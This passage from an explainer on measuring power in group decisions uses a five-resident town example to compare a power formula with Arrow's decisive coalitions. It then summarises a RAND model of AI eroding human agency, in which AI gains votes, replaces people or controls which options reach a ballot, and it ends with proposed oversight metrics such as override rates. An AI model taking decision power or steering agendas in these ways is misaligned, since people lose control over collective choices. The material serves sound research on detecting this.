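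Görlach and Motz derive the formula from five conditions, one of which, proportionality, reintroduces a measure of how large a change of preference is. Under this condition, if two changes have the same effect, the player is more powerful where the change was smaller. The size of a change is the denominator, w − w′, which is how much the player would lose if everyone adopted the new preferences. Suppose resident 5 has utilities of 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0 and would get the favourite project if everyone shared those preferences. Adopting the preferences of someone who puts the buses first is then a change of size 0.1. If resident 5's utilities were 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the size would be 0.8. Exchanging the park and the stadium in the ranking has size 0, because the council would build the clinic either way, and the formula leaves out changes of size 0.

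Despite this, the measure gives resident 5 a power of 1 in both of the town's cases. Only residents 3 and 4, who put the buses first, have preferences that would lead to a different project. If resident 5 had their preferences, the buses would win, just as they would if resident 5 were a dictator. The power is the same whether resident 5 would have to swap one pair of adjacent projects or three to adopt those preferences.

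The measure also ignores preferences that no one holds. No resident puts the stadium first, so a council that would never build one gets the same scores as a council that would build it if people wanted it. If everyone agrees, there are no different preferences to borrow and the score is undefined. Basteck and Lojkine object that the approach can't measure power in a game with only one player. This is a serious limitation for measuring the influence of a whole society treated as one player.

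### Groups that can settle a decision

Another approach ignores changes in individual preferences and identifies the groups that can get their way. A group is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the collective decision favors that option too. According to *Arrow's Decisive Coalitions*, Kenneth Arrow introduced the idea in his book *Social Choice and Individual Values*. In the town, any three residents are decisive.

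Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use decisive groups, or coalitions, to track whether people can still shape collective decisions as AI systems take on more of them. Their work, published by the research organisation RAND, is one attempt to measure the slow loss of influence that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It proposes three metrics:

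- The distribution of decisive coalitions. In the town, for example, each resident belongs to 11 of the 16 decisive coalitions. If the council secretly follows resident 5, there are still 16, but resident 5 belongs to all of them and each other resident to only 8.
- The size of minimal coalitions, which are decisive groups that would stop being decisive if they lost any member.
- The composition of minimal coalitions, including how many humans they contain.

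They describe three ways AI can reduce human agency. Humans can lose their place in decisions, AI systems can gain decision-making power, or AI systems can control the agenda by shaping which options reach people. The table shows the metrics' values if two AI systems get votes in the town, either in addition to the residents or in place of two of them.

| Who decides | Size of minimal coalitions | Number of minimal coalitions | Fewest residents in one |
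|---|---|---|---|
| Five residents, by majority | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Five residents and two AI systems, by majority | 4 | 35 | 2 |
| Three residents and two AI systems, by majority | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Resident 5 alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Replacing two residents with AI systems doesn't change the size or number of minimal coalitions. Only which members they contain shows that the two systems can now decide with the support of one resident.

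Moon and Boudreaux define the end state of lost agency as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. The last row fits that definition, although the member is human, so we need to track who is in the decisive coalitions to distinguish a human dictatorship from control by AI. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure.

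The two councils that gave the residents the same joint menu differ in which coalitions are decisive. Getting the buses takes three residents under one council and five under the other. But which coalitions are decisive depends on the decision rule, not on what people currently want. Any three of the five residents are decisive whether the vote for the clinic is 5–0 or 3–2, even though three would have to change their minds to alter the 5–0 result and only one to alter the 3–2 result. The metrics also can't distinguish ranking the buses second from ranking them last.

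Agenda control is harder to see in a count of votes. If an AI system chose which two projects went on the ballot, any three residents could still settle the vote, so the first row of the table wouldn't change. To detect the system's influence, a researcher would have to treat the choice of ballot as a decision too and ask who is decisive over it.

A person can also keep their vote but stop using their own judgement. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how long they have to decide and how many tasks the AI handles. If officials approve 99 out of 100 recommendations, the AI may be good at predicting what they want, or they may have stopped checking. One way to find out is to see whether the decisions changed when the officials' preferences did.
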